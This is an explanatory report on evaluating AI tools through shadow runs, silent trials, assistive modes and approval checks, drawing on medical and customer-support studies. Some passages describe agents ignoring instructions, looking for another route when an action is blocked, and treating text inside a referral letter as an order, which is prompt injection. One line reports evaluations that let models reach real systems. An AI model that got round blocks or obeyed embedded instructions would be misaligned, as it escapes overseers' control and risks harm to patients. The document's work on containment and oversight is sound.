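A tool that only returns a score is fairly easy to isolate, but an agent needs more care. If the referral tool can also book appointments and write to family doctors, telling it not to is not enough, because a language model may misread or ignore the instruction. The hospital should give the tool a login that has no permission to change anything, and block its outgoing email and other network traffic at a point the model cannot control. Even reading can have side effects. In some systems, opening a letter marks it as read, and staff may then assume that a colleague has dealt with it, so it is safer to give the tool a copy of each letter.

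The evaluators should then test the isolation. Before the first live letter, they can tell the agent to book an appointment for a fictional patient, cancel it and email the family doctor, and confirm that every attempt fails. After the first day, they can search the hospital's logs for any change made under the tool's login. They should repeat both checks after each update. They also need to check the screens and shared folders that staff use for stray scores.

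Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a failure of isolation. Wu built a tool to check the output of an AI agent system for plausible falsehoods, and designed it to observe without changing anything. But previews of the tool saved their scores in the real records. Its automated tests also ran on the live machine, and for about two months they added invented failures to the score history around three times a day. Wu discovered this only when collecting that history to decide whether the shadow run had gone well. Preview and test programs therefore need separate storage as much as the tool does.

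The consequences can be more serious when an agent has network access. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach real organisations' systems.

Evaluators must also decide what reply the agent gets when they block an action. If the booking system returns an error, the agent may look for another way to make the booking. If it returns a false confirmation, the agent may try to tell the patient about an appointment that does not exist. As in a replay, the best approach is usually to record the first action the agent proposes and end the run there.

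### Output that staff never see, and output they see afterwards

In the strictest kind of shadow run, the staff never see the tool's output. Some organisations may prefer to have the reader record and lock a decision before seeing whether the tool agreed. The reader can then explain a disagreement while the letter is still fresh in their mind, and correct a mistake while there is time to help the patient.

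However, if the reader can change the decision, the tool is affecting cases, and the hospital is using a cautious form of assistive mode. Even if the first decision has to stand, readers may learn from the tool over several weeks and start to notice the phrases it flags. They may also take less care over the first reading because they know a second opinion is coming. The hospital should therefore hide the output for a fixed period and only then try showing it after each decision, storing both the locked decision and any revised one.

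### The kidney-ultrasound trial

Kwong and colleagues' test of a kidney model shows that a shadow run can reveal a problem whose cause is hard to identify. Some infants have a swollen kidney because urine does not drain from it properly. The swelling often goes away without treatment, but some infants need surgery, and doctors may monitor them for years with repeated scans and sometimes painful tests. The model uses an ultrasound image to estimate whether the kidney has an obstruction that will need surgery.

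The team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients, and tested the model on a random fifth of them. The model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. From August to December 2020, a separate research team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran the model on 523 scans from 150 patients. The doctors treated these patients as usual and did not see the predictions. The model flagged every scan as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100%, its specificity was 0% and its AUROC was 0.50.

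The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed. The new patients averaged 35 weeks old instead of 61, and the share of obstructed kidneys on the right side was different. The team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. Setting all the ages to zero raised it to 0.57, and doing the same with the sides gave 0.54.

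The actual cause was the image file format. The original images were jpegs and the new ones pngs, and running both through the same cropping and adjustment steps had not removed the difference. When the team saved the new images as jpegs and loaded them again, the AUROC on the same 523 scans rose to 0.85. Without age and side it was 0.84, so the file format accounted for nearly all of the failure. The first result had contained a clue, because the confidence interval for its AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model was giving practically every scan the same score. A fault in the input could easily cause that, while a change in the patients rarely would.

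The 0.85 was not a fair test of the repaired model, because the team had tried several repairs on those scans and kept the one that worked. It therefore retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.91 and the sensitivity was 97%, but the specificity was still only 54%. The model wrongly flagged about 293 of the 636 scans without an obstruction and correctly flagged about 73 others, so about four in five flags were wrong.

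Whether this is good enough depends on how doctors would use the result. A model that clears about half of the healthy kidneys and misses few obstructed ones could spare some infants an invasive test, but its flags would be a poor reason to operate. The team chose the threshold to give 90% sensitivity, and the live figure was higher, so a stricter threshold might remove some false alarms, though it would also need testing on new scans.

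The accuracy figures also have weaknesses. A kidney counted as obstructed if the patient had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. The team treated repeated scans of the same patient as independent, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Both trials took place in one hospital. The first trial still served its purpose, because it showed that doctors using the model in August 2020 would have received a warning about every infant.

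### Shadow runs in other hospitals

Most published shadow runs are less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched for trials published between 2015 and 2025. It included 75 of the 891 articles found, according to its preprint (since published in *Nature Health*). Nearly all 75 reported technical scores such as the AUROC. Far fewer reported whether anyone had checked the model's output against what was actually wrong with the patients in that hospital, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The articles also included relatively little about how staff would work with the model or what patients thought of it.

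In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), lead researcher Lana Tikhomirov says some trials used measures with no clinical value. Silent trials have no formal guidelines yet, but CANAIRI, an international project that McCradden and colleagues introduced in 2025, is writing some. Its members want the trials to cover data security, the choice of thresholds and whether the tool fits into the working day. McCradden, who leads the project, would like silent trials to become mandatory. This seems reasonable for tools that affect diagnosis or treatment, but a rule that only requires a trial would not help much if hospitals could meet it by reporting another AUROC.

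*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay in hospital for more than three days. The model was right in 88% of old cases. The hospital then ran it silently on 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024, and it was right in 77.6%. The share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%, and chance is an unlikely explanation with samples of this size, although the paper describes the live results as consistent with the earlier test.

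Length of stay is a convenient outcome for a shadow run because the hospital learns it for every patient, usually soon, so the selective labels problem hardly arises. But the study's comparison with doctors used 50 old cases and a different model, so the live trial does not show whether the silent model did better than the staff working alongside it.

In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) used a shadow run to choose which abnormalities should move a chest X-ray to the front of the queue at hospitals in Greater Manchester. Their tool can detect 124 kinds of abnormality. In June and July 2024, it ran silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested at seven hospital trusts.

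| Abnormalities that count as a flag | Sensitivity in past cancer cases | X-rays flagged in the shadow run | Estimated cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 1,490 | 125 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 2,987 | 132 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 5,234 | 134 |

The hospitals chose the middle setting. Compared with the shortest list, it moves about 1,500 more X-rays up the queue and catches an estimated seven more cancers, or roughly one for every 214 extra X-rays. Managers could not sensibly debate whether that is worthwhile without knowing how often each abnormality turns up in ordinary referrals.

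But the cancer figures do not come from the shadow run, because nobody followed up the 13,802 X-rays. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% of them showed a cancer, and took the sensitivity from a separate group of 1,282 past patients with confirmed lung cancer. The original X-ray reports for all of these patients mentioned something abnormal, so the study measures how well the tool finds cancers that radiologists had also noticed, and cannot show whether it would find the ones they miss. Some authors worked for the company that makes the tool. The study is weak evidence that the tool works, though these problems don't make it a bad way to choose a setting.

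### Outside medicine

Air traffic controllers have used shadow trials for other tools, and the UK has been preparing one for AI. In Project Bluebird, NATS, the country's main air traffic control company, is working with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to develop AI agents that could give instructions to aircraft. According to Aerospace America, the partners planned a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive the positions and paths of real aircraft as they flew. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, told IBTimes UK that they aimed to run such trials by the end of the project that year. They do not seem to have published any results.

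A shadow trial cannot show the consequences of the agent's instructions, because the aircraft follow the human controller's instructions instead. The project therefore also uses a simulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a model of the airspace in which simulated aircraft respond to the agent, at up to 200 times normal speed, and qualified controllers judge the agent's performance. The project still needs the live trial, which uses real traffic, because the simulator may get those consequences wrong.

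Wu's monitoring tool is a smaller example, but Wu has published the results and, before reading the shadow data, wrote down three conditions for switching the tool on. Every recurring false alarm had to have been fixed. The tool had to have found at least one real problem or raised no alarms at all during the shadow period. And it had to cost almost nothing on days when it found nothing.

On its first live run, just before the official period began, the tool mistook a repeated star rating for meaningless filler text. About ten sources used the same rating, so the false alarm would have recurred every day, and Wu fixed the problem that day. The tool then raised no alarms for 26 days, which met all three conditions, and Wu switched it on. It raised none in the next 12 days of live use either. Wu had committed in advance to reporting such a result honestly, and says that the tool's live accuracy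 is undefined because there is nothing to calculate it from.

A tool that was not working at all would also have met the conditions, since it would have raised no alarms and cost nothing. This was a real possibility, because Wu found that the setting for switching the tool on had never been connected, and on the first day of live use its verdicts had no effect on the scores they were supposed to change. The tool had also missed all four of the new kinds of falsehood in an earlier test. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because 26 days without one are compatible with a false alarm on as many as one day in nine. Wu is also the sole author, judging a tool they developed with an AI model.

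Adding known cases to the live stream is an easy way to close the gap. The referral desk could send the tool five invented urgent letters each week, with a label that keeps them out of the readers' queue and the statistics. If the tool doesn't flag them, the evaluators know something has broken.

### Four weeks at the referral desk

In four weeks the desk receives 4,000 letters, of which about 80 are urgent. Suppose the tool flags 72 of the 80, a sensitivity of 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 95%, so the tool might be missing anywhere from one urgent patient in 20 to nearly one in five. The evaluators can also compare the tool with the readers, who worked without it.

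| Urgent letters | Tool flagged | Tool did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader marked urgent | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Reader marked routine | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The tool caught two more urgent letters than the readers, but that does not show that it is better. Of the 12 letters that only one of them caught, the tool caught seven and the readers five, a split that could easily be chance. Their different mistakes are more interesting, because together they caught 77 of the 80 urgent letters.

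The evaluators should check why the tool missed eight letters. Suppose four of them arrived as faxes it could not read, so it never scored them. These should still count as misses, because the hospital will go on receiving faxes, and the tool's accuracy on other letters does not help a patient whose letter it cannot read. Leaving them out would raise the reported share of letters caught from 90% (72 of 80) to 95% (72 of 76).

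The table also assumes that the hospital knows about the three urgent letters that both the reader and the tool missed. These are the hardest to find because they look like the letters that really are routine. If the reader and the tool agree that about 3,000 letters are routine, specialists might check a random 400. Even if none of those are urgent, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or about 22 urgent letters among the 3,000. The tool would then have caught 72 of 99 urgent letters, or 73%. A shadow run can measure fairly well how the tool compares with the readers, but the number of patients they both miss may stay uncertain for a long time.

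### What changes when staff see the output

Once staff can see the flags, they may not catch all 77 urgent letters. To do so, they would have to pick the tool's seven extra finds out from nearly 400 false alarms and still notice the five urgent letters the tool missed. If they relied only on the flags, they would catch 72, and if the false alarms made them hurry through everything else, they might catch fewer than the 70 they catch now.

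The hospital's routines may change too. A manager who sees that the tool caught more urgent letters than the readers did might move a reader to another department. The team using the tool would then be smaller and busier than it was in the trial.

Acting on a model's output changes the outcomes the hospital uses to judge the model. Corbin and colleagues built their models to discourage unnecessary blood tests. If doctors skip the tests whose results are easy to predict, the hospital will lose the results for the cases the model predicts best, and the model will seem to get worse. The shadow period may be the hospital's last chance to measure the tool on outcomes it has not influenced, so the data is worth keeping as a baseline. After launch, Corbin and colleagues' software can also show predictions for a random selection of cases, which maintains a small comparison group.

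### Correct warnings that nobody acts on

In the example, the tool correctly flagged seven patients' referrals as urgent, but the readers put them in the routine queue. The hospital had the warnings in its database while these patients waited. Is it acceptable to run a trial this way?

One argument in its favour is that nobody knew the warnings were correct. They were seven of 464 flags, most of them wrong, and the trial was meant to find out whether such flags deserve attention. The patients also got the same care they would have had without the trial. Acting too soon can be dangerous, since anyone who had acted on the kidney model's first set of warnings might have sent healthy infants for painful tests.

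This argument is fairly convincing while nobody has read the flags. It is much weaker once an evaluator reads a letter showing that the patient clearly needs urgent care and sees that the appointment is two months away. The evaluator's knowledge then comes from the letter and doesn't depend on the tool's accuracy. A doctor who came across the same letter by accident would be expected to speak up, and it is hard to see why a research protocol should change that.

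A hospital can avoid the situation by ensuring that nobody looks until the trial is over, or that nobody can identify the patients. Bramley and colleagues anonymised all their data before analysing them, so an evaluator who noticed a likely cancer presumably could not have identified the patient. Anonymising the data protected privacy, and radiologists were still reading every X-ray in the usual way. But a hospital that takes either approach is still choosing not to know, which is harder to defend when a missed case could be fatal and a check would take little effort.

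At the referral desk, a clinician who works neither on the desk nor on the evaluation could check the letters that the tool flags and the reader marks routine. There are at most about 100 of these a week, which would take about eight hours to read at five minutes each. The clinician would read them without relying on the score, and move a patient up the queue only if the letter itself justified it. The trial would lose little, since the tool's flag and the reader's decision are already in the database and would still count unchanged. It could no longer show what happens to those few patients if they wait, but no hospital should want to find that out. The readers might change their habits if they heard about each correction at once, so the clinician could save general feedback for the end of the trial.

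Hospitals also differ over who should approve such arrangements. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, an ethics board in the United States would review a shadow study, usually by a faster procedure, and decide whether the tool counts as a medical device. The Greater Manchester trial ran as a service evaluation, which did not need formal ethical approval, and the researchers considered it unnecessary to involve patients. Kwong and colleagues asked families, and 68% of the 44 who replied supported the use of AI in their care. The question was about AI in general, so families might feel differently about a hidden warning concerning their own child.

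Whoever approves the trial should decide in advance who reads the disagreements and how quickly. Weekly reading may be enough for referrals, where even urgent patients usually wait some days for an appointment. For a condition like sepsis, which can kill within hours, the clinician would have to read each disagreement almost as soon as it appeared. If the hospital cannot arrange this, it should keep the hidden period as short as it can.

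## Restricting the system to an assistive role

When the hidden period ends, the hospital can start showing the tool's output to the desk's readers. The protection the readers provide then depends on what they still do themselves and whether they can notice a mistake.

### Four forms of assistance

With a *second opinion*, the reader records a decision and only then sees whether the tool flagged the letter. With a *flag or ranking*, the reader sees the score first and uses it to decide which letters to read soonest or most carefully. With a *draft*, the tool writes a reply to the family doctor, and a member of staff edits and sends it. With a *proposed action*, the tool specifies the complete action, such as booking an appointment on Tuesday at ten, and a member of staff approves or rejects it.

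| Form | What the person still does | Error that can reach the patient | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Reads the whole letter and decides | The reader gives up a correct decision, or reader and tool miss the same letter | The reader, who already has reasons for the first decision |
| Flag or ranking | Decides, but reads some letters later or faster | An urgent letter without a flag gets a late or hasty reading | The reader, if they still read unflagged letters properly and in time |
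| Draft | Checks, edits and sends the text | A false statement or an omission in a well-written letter | The editor, if they compare it with the file; the recipient may notice a false statement but rarely an omission |
| Proposed action | Approves or rejects | A wrong booking or discharge | The approver, if they open the original letter; otherwise perhaps nobody until the patient complains |

A second opinion saves no time, because the readers still spend 83 hours a week reading and then have to reconsider the disagreements. But the hospital can make it fairly safe with a rule that the tool's output may only move a patient up the queue. In the four-week shadow run, the readers caught five urgent letters that the tool missed, and under this rule the tool's output could not have moved any of them down the queue. The remaining risk is booking too many early appointments. If the readers accepted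 all 98 false alarms a week, those alone would exceed the clinic's 80 early appointments.

A tool that only ranks letters can still harm a patient. If the readers work through the letters in order of score and run out of time on Friday, an urgent letter with a low score waits until Monday without anyone having decided to delay it.

Freshworks, which sells customer-service software, has a setting that saves an AI agent's email replies as private notes for staff to insert, edit or ignore. The company calls this "shadow mode", but it is a form of assistance because staff can see the drafts. Freshworks suggests comparing the drafts with the replies that staff finally send, but the two will often look alike simply because the reply began as a copy of the draft.

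### Enforcing the restriction

As in the shadow run, an instruction in the prompt is not enough to stop the tool from booking appointments without approval, so other software has to refuse unapproved bookings whatever the model produces. The model processes the prompt together with the referral letter, and it may treat a sentence in the letter such as "please book the first available slot" as an order.

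The read-only login from the shadow run is enough for second opinions and flags. A tool that writes drafts needs to save them, so the hospital can give it a function that saves drafts but none that sends them. Approvals for proposed actions should be kept in another system. The tool places a request in a queue, and the booking system carries it out only after a member of staff has approved it under their own login. Each approval should apply to one patient, clinic and time, so that any later change needs a new approval, and the tool's login must not be able to approve anything.

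*Safe Rollout*, guidance from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes a series of steps for introducing automated workflows. A workflow starts in report-only mode and changes nothing. In *staged* mode, it shows people the changes it would make. In what GitHub calls *shadow evaluation*, it makes the changes in a disposable copy of the system. (This differs from shadow running as described above, which aims to hide the output from staff.) In the last step, the workflow writes directly to the live system.

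According to GitHub, staged mode is usually enough when the main worry is the quality of the workflow's decisions. If the writes themselves could go wrong, the organisation needs the disposable copy. For example, the referral tool might propose sensible bookings but create two of them whenever a patient's letter arrives by both fax and email. Staff who look at one proposal at a time might never notice, but duplicate appointments would be easy to find in a test copy of the booking system.

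GitHub also recommends saving each prediction at the time of the decision and recording whether a person or a program made each later correction. Otherwise, an overnight clean-up script's edit to a booking could be mistaken for a staff member rejecting the tool's choice.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The best evidence on flags and rankings comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the trial used an AI system to give each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results, which showed 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected.

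Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not conclusive evidence of better screening. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022.

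| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count the new method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that margin. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so they do not establish the 12% cut in later diagnoses that ecancer reported. The higher sensitivity with AI is better evidence of an improvement (p = 0.031).

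These figures come from a trial in which a radiologist still read every mammogram, so they do not show that screening would be safe without one. They also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. A pilot lasting a few months could not have produced the interval-cancer results, which came out in January 2026, after the last women entered the trial in December 2022.

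### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much Penda had to change before clinicians used the tool well.

In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's staff checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians had ignored correct advice in many of them. Penda then made the tool run automatically. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

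Penda took several attempts to get the tool's timing right. At first the tool ran when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Penda changed the tool to run whenever a clinician finished typing in an important field. It also had to relax the threshold for red warnings about the patient's history, which were so frequent that clinicians might have started ignoring them. Penda added the green tick late in the process because clinicians were waiting in case a warning appeared. Only by watching clinicians at work did Penda discover that the tool became too slow to be useful when many of them used it at once. Its engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

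From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. It ran the tool silently for the other half, so it knew which warnings they would have received. This is a good design for any organisation with enough staff, because it keeps an unassisted comparison group after the assistance begins.

In the first month, the tool hardly changed what clinicians did. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warning. Penda responded by coaching clinicians, appointing an enthusiastic user at each clinic, and telling clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. That share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

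Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, after the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), though their visits took a few minutes longer. But the physicians judged written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be only in the notes. Ranking clinicians by how many red warnings they leave unresolved also rewards them for agreeing with the tool when it is wrong. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

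The study also includes two deaths in which the warnings might have changed the outcome. A young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult had produced several red warnings, which the clinician could not see because they were in the comparison group. An infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout, when clinicians with the tool could not reliably see its warnings. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

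*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate trial that measured patient outcomes. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI Consult and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, the value for no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and they conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible.

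Physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe to some degree. The clinicians had followed 195 of the warnings completely, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the reviewers thought their response unjustified in 716 cases. In these clinics, clinicians seem to have failed to act on good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

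The trial also shows why restrictions enforced outside the model need testing. Penda controlled access to AI Consult through each clinician's login, but a configuration error temporarily gave some of the comparison group access, which affected 45 visits.

### Automation bias

In live work, nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong, so most of the evidence on automation bias comes from experiments with known answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold. They were right to do so 29 times and wrong 38 times, which means they gave up a correct answer in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

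The rate at which reviewers adopt an AI system's errors depends on the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of an AI system for examining lung tissue in which pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted 10% of its errors. A hospital needs the 10% figure to estimate what would happen if the system got worse. If the system made four times as many errors and the pathologists were no more alert, they would adopt about 48 of them.

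Showing the reasons for a recommendation may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. If they are right, telling readers in training to stay alert will probably reduce over-reliance less than giving them fewer outputs to check.

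### Judging before or after seeing the output

A reader who decides before seeing the tool's opinion has an independent view to compare with it, but the evidence that this improves results is mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 clinicians, who diagnosed written cases. In both, the AI system and the clinician each made an assessment, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% when they used conventional resources instead.

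Both orders beat working without AI, but the three-point gap between them, among 70 clinicians, is weak evidence for preferring either. *AI Consilium* reports that neither order was clearly better than the AI alone, and that two earlier trials with GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. The cases were prepared, so somebody had already collected the relevant facts for the AI. A person may contribute more at a referral desk with unreadable faxes and missing pages.

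Even if accuracy is the same in both orders, a pilot should start with the reader's own judgement because the hospital can then count how often the output changed that first decision and whether the change was right, as in the tumour-cell experiment. If the flag is on screen from the start, the hospital can see only the final decision. Once the desk moves to showing flags first to save time, it could keep the older order for a random tenth of letters. This would give about 100 comparisons a week, though only two would be urgent letters.

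### From approval to selective automation

The company T-Tech used acceptance and rejection by staff to decide which work needed no approval. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. The company first logged what its customer-support operators did on screen, usually for at least a week, and trained a language model to predict their next action.

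In the next stage, the model proposed actions to operators. It could take harmless steps on its own, such as opening a tab, but needed approval to send a message or end a conversation. An operator who disagreed rejected the proposal and did the work by hand until the next step that needed approval. Each approval or rejection became a label, and each correction became a training example. Operators accepted 92% of proposals to transfer a chat and 87% of proposed clicks, but only 51% of proposed messages.

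The company then used these labels to train a second model, the *critic*, to predict whether an operator would accept a proposed action. The system acts if the critic's score is above a threshold, and otherwise an operator takes over. T-Tech sets the threshold so that operators would have accepted a target share of the automated actions, for example 90%. It trains separate models for different types of customer problem, and still requires operator approval for types with too few examples. A person also checks the end of every conversation until the results are good enough.

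T-Tech compared average operator time per customer in three experiments.

| Automated system compared with | Customers per group | Seconds before | Seconds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators working alone | 15,500 | 227 | 139 |
| An older scripted chatbot, with operators as backup | 77,000 | 125 | 105 |
| The same system with a final human check | 17,000 | 188 | 150 |

The first comparison shows a 39% saving. The paper reports a 25% saving for the last comparison, although its averages give 20%. The system completed 45% of conversations without an operator, and blind scoring of sampled conversations found no significant change in quality.

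The 45% may overstate how many problems the system solved. If a customer stopped replying, the company counted the conversation as automated after a time limit, and treated any later message as a new conversation. The paper is also unclear about how much the system did unsupervised. It describes messages going out in the final stage once the critic approves them, but its ethics statement says a human must explicitly approve a message before it is sent. The results come from one company's own data, in a workflow with standard screens and many repeated requests.

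### What a high acceptance rate means

Suppose the referral tool proposes what to do with each of 1,000 letters, and staff accept 97% of the proposals. This could mean that the tool is very good, or that it is mediocre and staff are accepting its proposals with little or no checking. In the table, staff never reject a correct proposal.

| | Good tool, careful staff | Weaker tool, inattentive staff |
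|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 30 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals that staff reject | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong proposals that staff accept | 0 | 70 |
| Acceptance rate | 97% | 97% |
| Planted errors that staff catch, out of 50 | 50 | About 15 |
| Errors in a blind review of 200 accepted proposals | 0 | About 14 |

The last two rows show how to tell the two apart. Evaluators plant errors by mixing proposals they know to be wrong into the normal queue. If staff approve one, the evaluators cancel it before it takes effect. If staff catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the true share they catch is probably between 19% and 44%. That is precise enough to show that the checking is poor. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which cases are tests.

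Researchers use the same technique to study automation bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether a prompt to think again would reduce this bias. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with advice from a language model, some of it deliberately wrong.

Planted errors have to be about as hard to notice as real ones. Staff would easily spot an appointment for a patient who died last year, so a test made of such cases would make them look more careful than they are. Planting many errors also makes errors more common than usual, which may make staff more alert, so planting a few each week over a long period is probably better than planting 50 on one day.

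In a *blind second review*, another qualified person sorts a random sample of the accepted letters without seeing the tool's proposal or the first person's decision. This takes more time, nearly 17 hours for 200 letters, but it finds real mistakes that got through. Each method can also be used to check the other. If staff rejected 30 wrong proposals and catch 30% of planted errors, the tool probably made about 100 errors (30 ÷ 0.3), and 70 of them should be among the accepted letters. If the estimate from the blind review is much higher than 70, the planted errors were too easy to spot.

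A low acceptance rate can be just as misleading. Borovkov and colleagues examined samples from 9,370 rejected proposals and estimated that 37% had been acceptable. For example, the operator had wanted softer wording or preferred to make an optional check first. Only 43% were clearly the model's mistakes. The hospital can help distinguish these cases by offering a few reasons for rejection, such as "wrong", "missing a step" and "fine, but I would word it differently".

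These distinctions matter more once the labels train a critic, because the critic learns what staff accept, whether or not they are right to accept it. If staff at the desk let seven in ten errors through, a critic trained on their clicks would learn to approve many of the same errors, and the tool could meet a 90% acceptance target while being right less than 90% of the time. T-Tech's blind quality scoring is therefore more reassuring than its acceptance rates.

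### When approval becomes a formality

The most common objection to relying on human approval is that it stops being a real check, because a person who has approved several hundred good proposals in a row will look less closely at the next one. The organisation then has a recorded approval for every decision and somebody to blame, but little extra safety. Penda's first month showed a similar problem, although the clinicians there were ignoring the tool more than obeying it. They had to acknowledge red warnings, but the pop-up alone hardly changed their decisions.

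The objection is right about what happens by default, but an organisation can find out whether it is happening. If staff catch 30% of planted errors, the hospital should assume that approval will remove 30% of the tool's mistakes, and set the tool's permissions as though the rest will reach patients. It can also ask for fewer approvals. Approving 1,000 proposals a week at ten seconds each takes a reader under three hours, which is too little time to have read the letters. The same person could read 100 doubtful letters properly in a little over eight hours. The desk would then need another way to check the other 900, such as the blind review.

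Requiring approval has some value even when staff approve carelessly, as long as another system enforces the requirement. If a fault makes the tool propose 5,000 bookings overnight, staff will find an unusually long queue in the morning, before any patient has received a letter.

An organisation can also test whether an approval step is worth keeping. T-Tech compared its system with and without the final human check, and found that removing the check saved time without a detectable loss of quality. That result is a reasonable basis for dropping a check on actions that are easy to correct, but a poor one for dropping the check on discharging patients from a waiting list, because a rare but serious mistake would barely change an average quality score. For such decisions, the hospital should keep the approval step and give the approver enough time to read the letter.

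## Recording failures

Acceptance rates are a poor measure of how often a tool is wrong, so the hospital has to count failures directly. It should decide what counts as a failure before the pilot starts. Otherwise one reviewer may leave out a mistake that a reader corrected in time while another includes it, and the weekly figure will depend on which reviewer was on duty.

### What counts as a failure

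| Failure | Count it when | Do not count it when |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | The tool's answer differs from the one reviewers settle on | The reader disagreed with the tool, but reviewers sided with the tool |
| Missing output | The tool gives no answer, or reports that the letter lacks a fact it contains | The family doctor withdrew the letter before the tool was due to score it |
| Late output | The answer arrives after the reader has opened the letter | The tool was slow but still in time |
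| Action outside permission | The tool does something it has no permission to do, or tries to | A member of staff approved that exact action |
| Correct output misused | The tool was right, and a person ignored or misapplied its answer | A person followed a wrong answer (a wrong output) |
| Error caught by a person | The tool was wrong, and someone corrected it before it affected the patient | The person changed only the wording |

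The categories overlap because an error that a reader catches is also a wrong output. The reviewer should enter such an error once and note that someone caught it. When a reader misuses a correct answer, the hospital should count that separately, as a failure of the pilot rather than an error by the tool.

*The 10% nobody is counting*, an opinion piece in The Medical Republic on AI note-taking tools, argues for recording errors even when they are caught before a patient is harmed. When a doctor corrects an invented medicine dose, the tool has still failed. A hospital that counts only the errors that reach patients will not know how much it depends on staff to catch the rest until they miss some.

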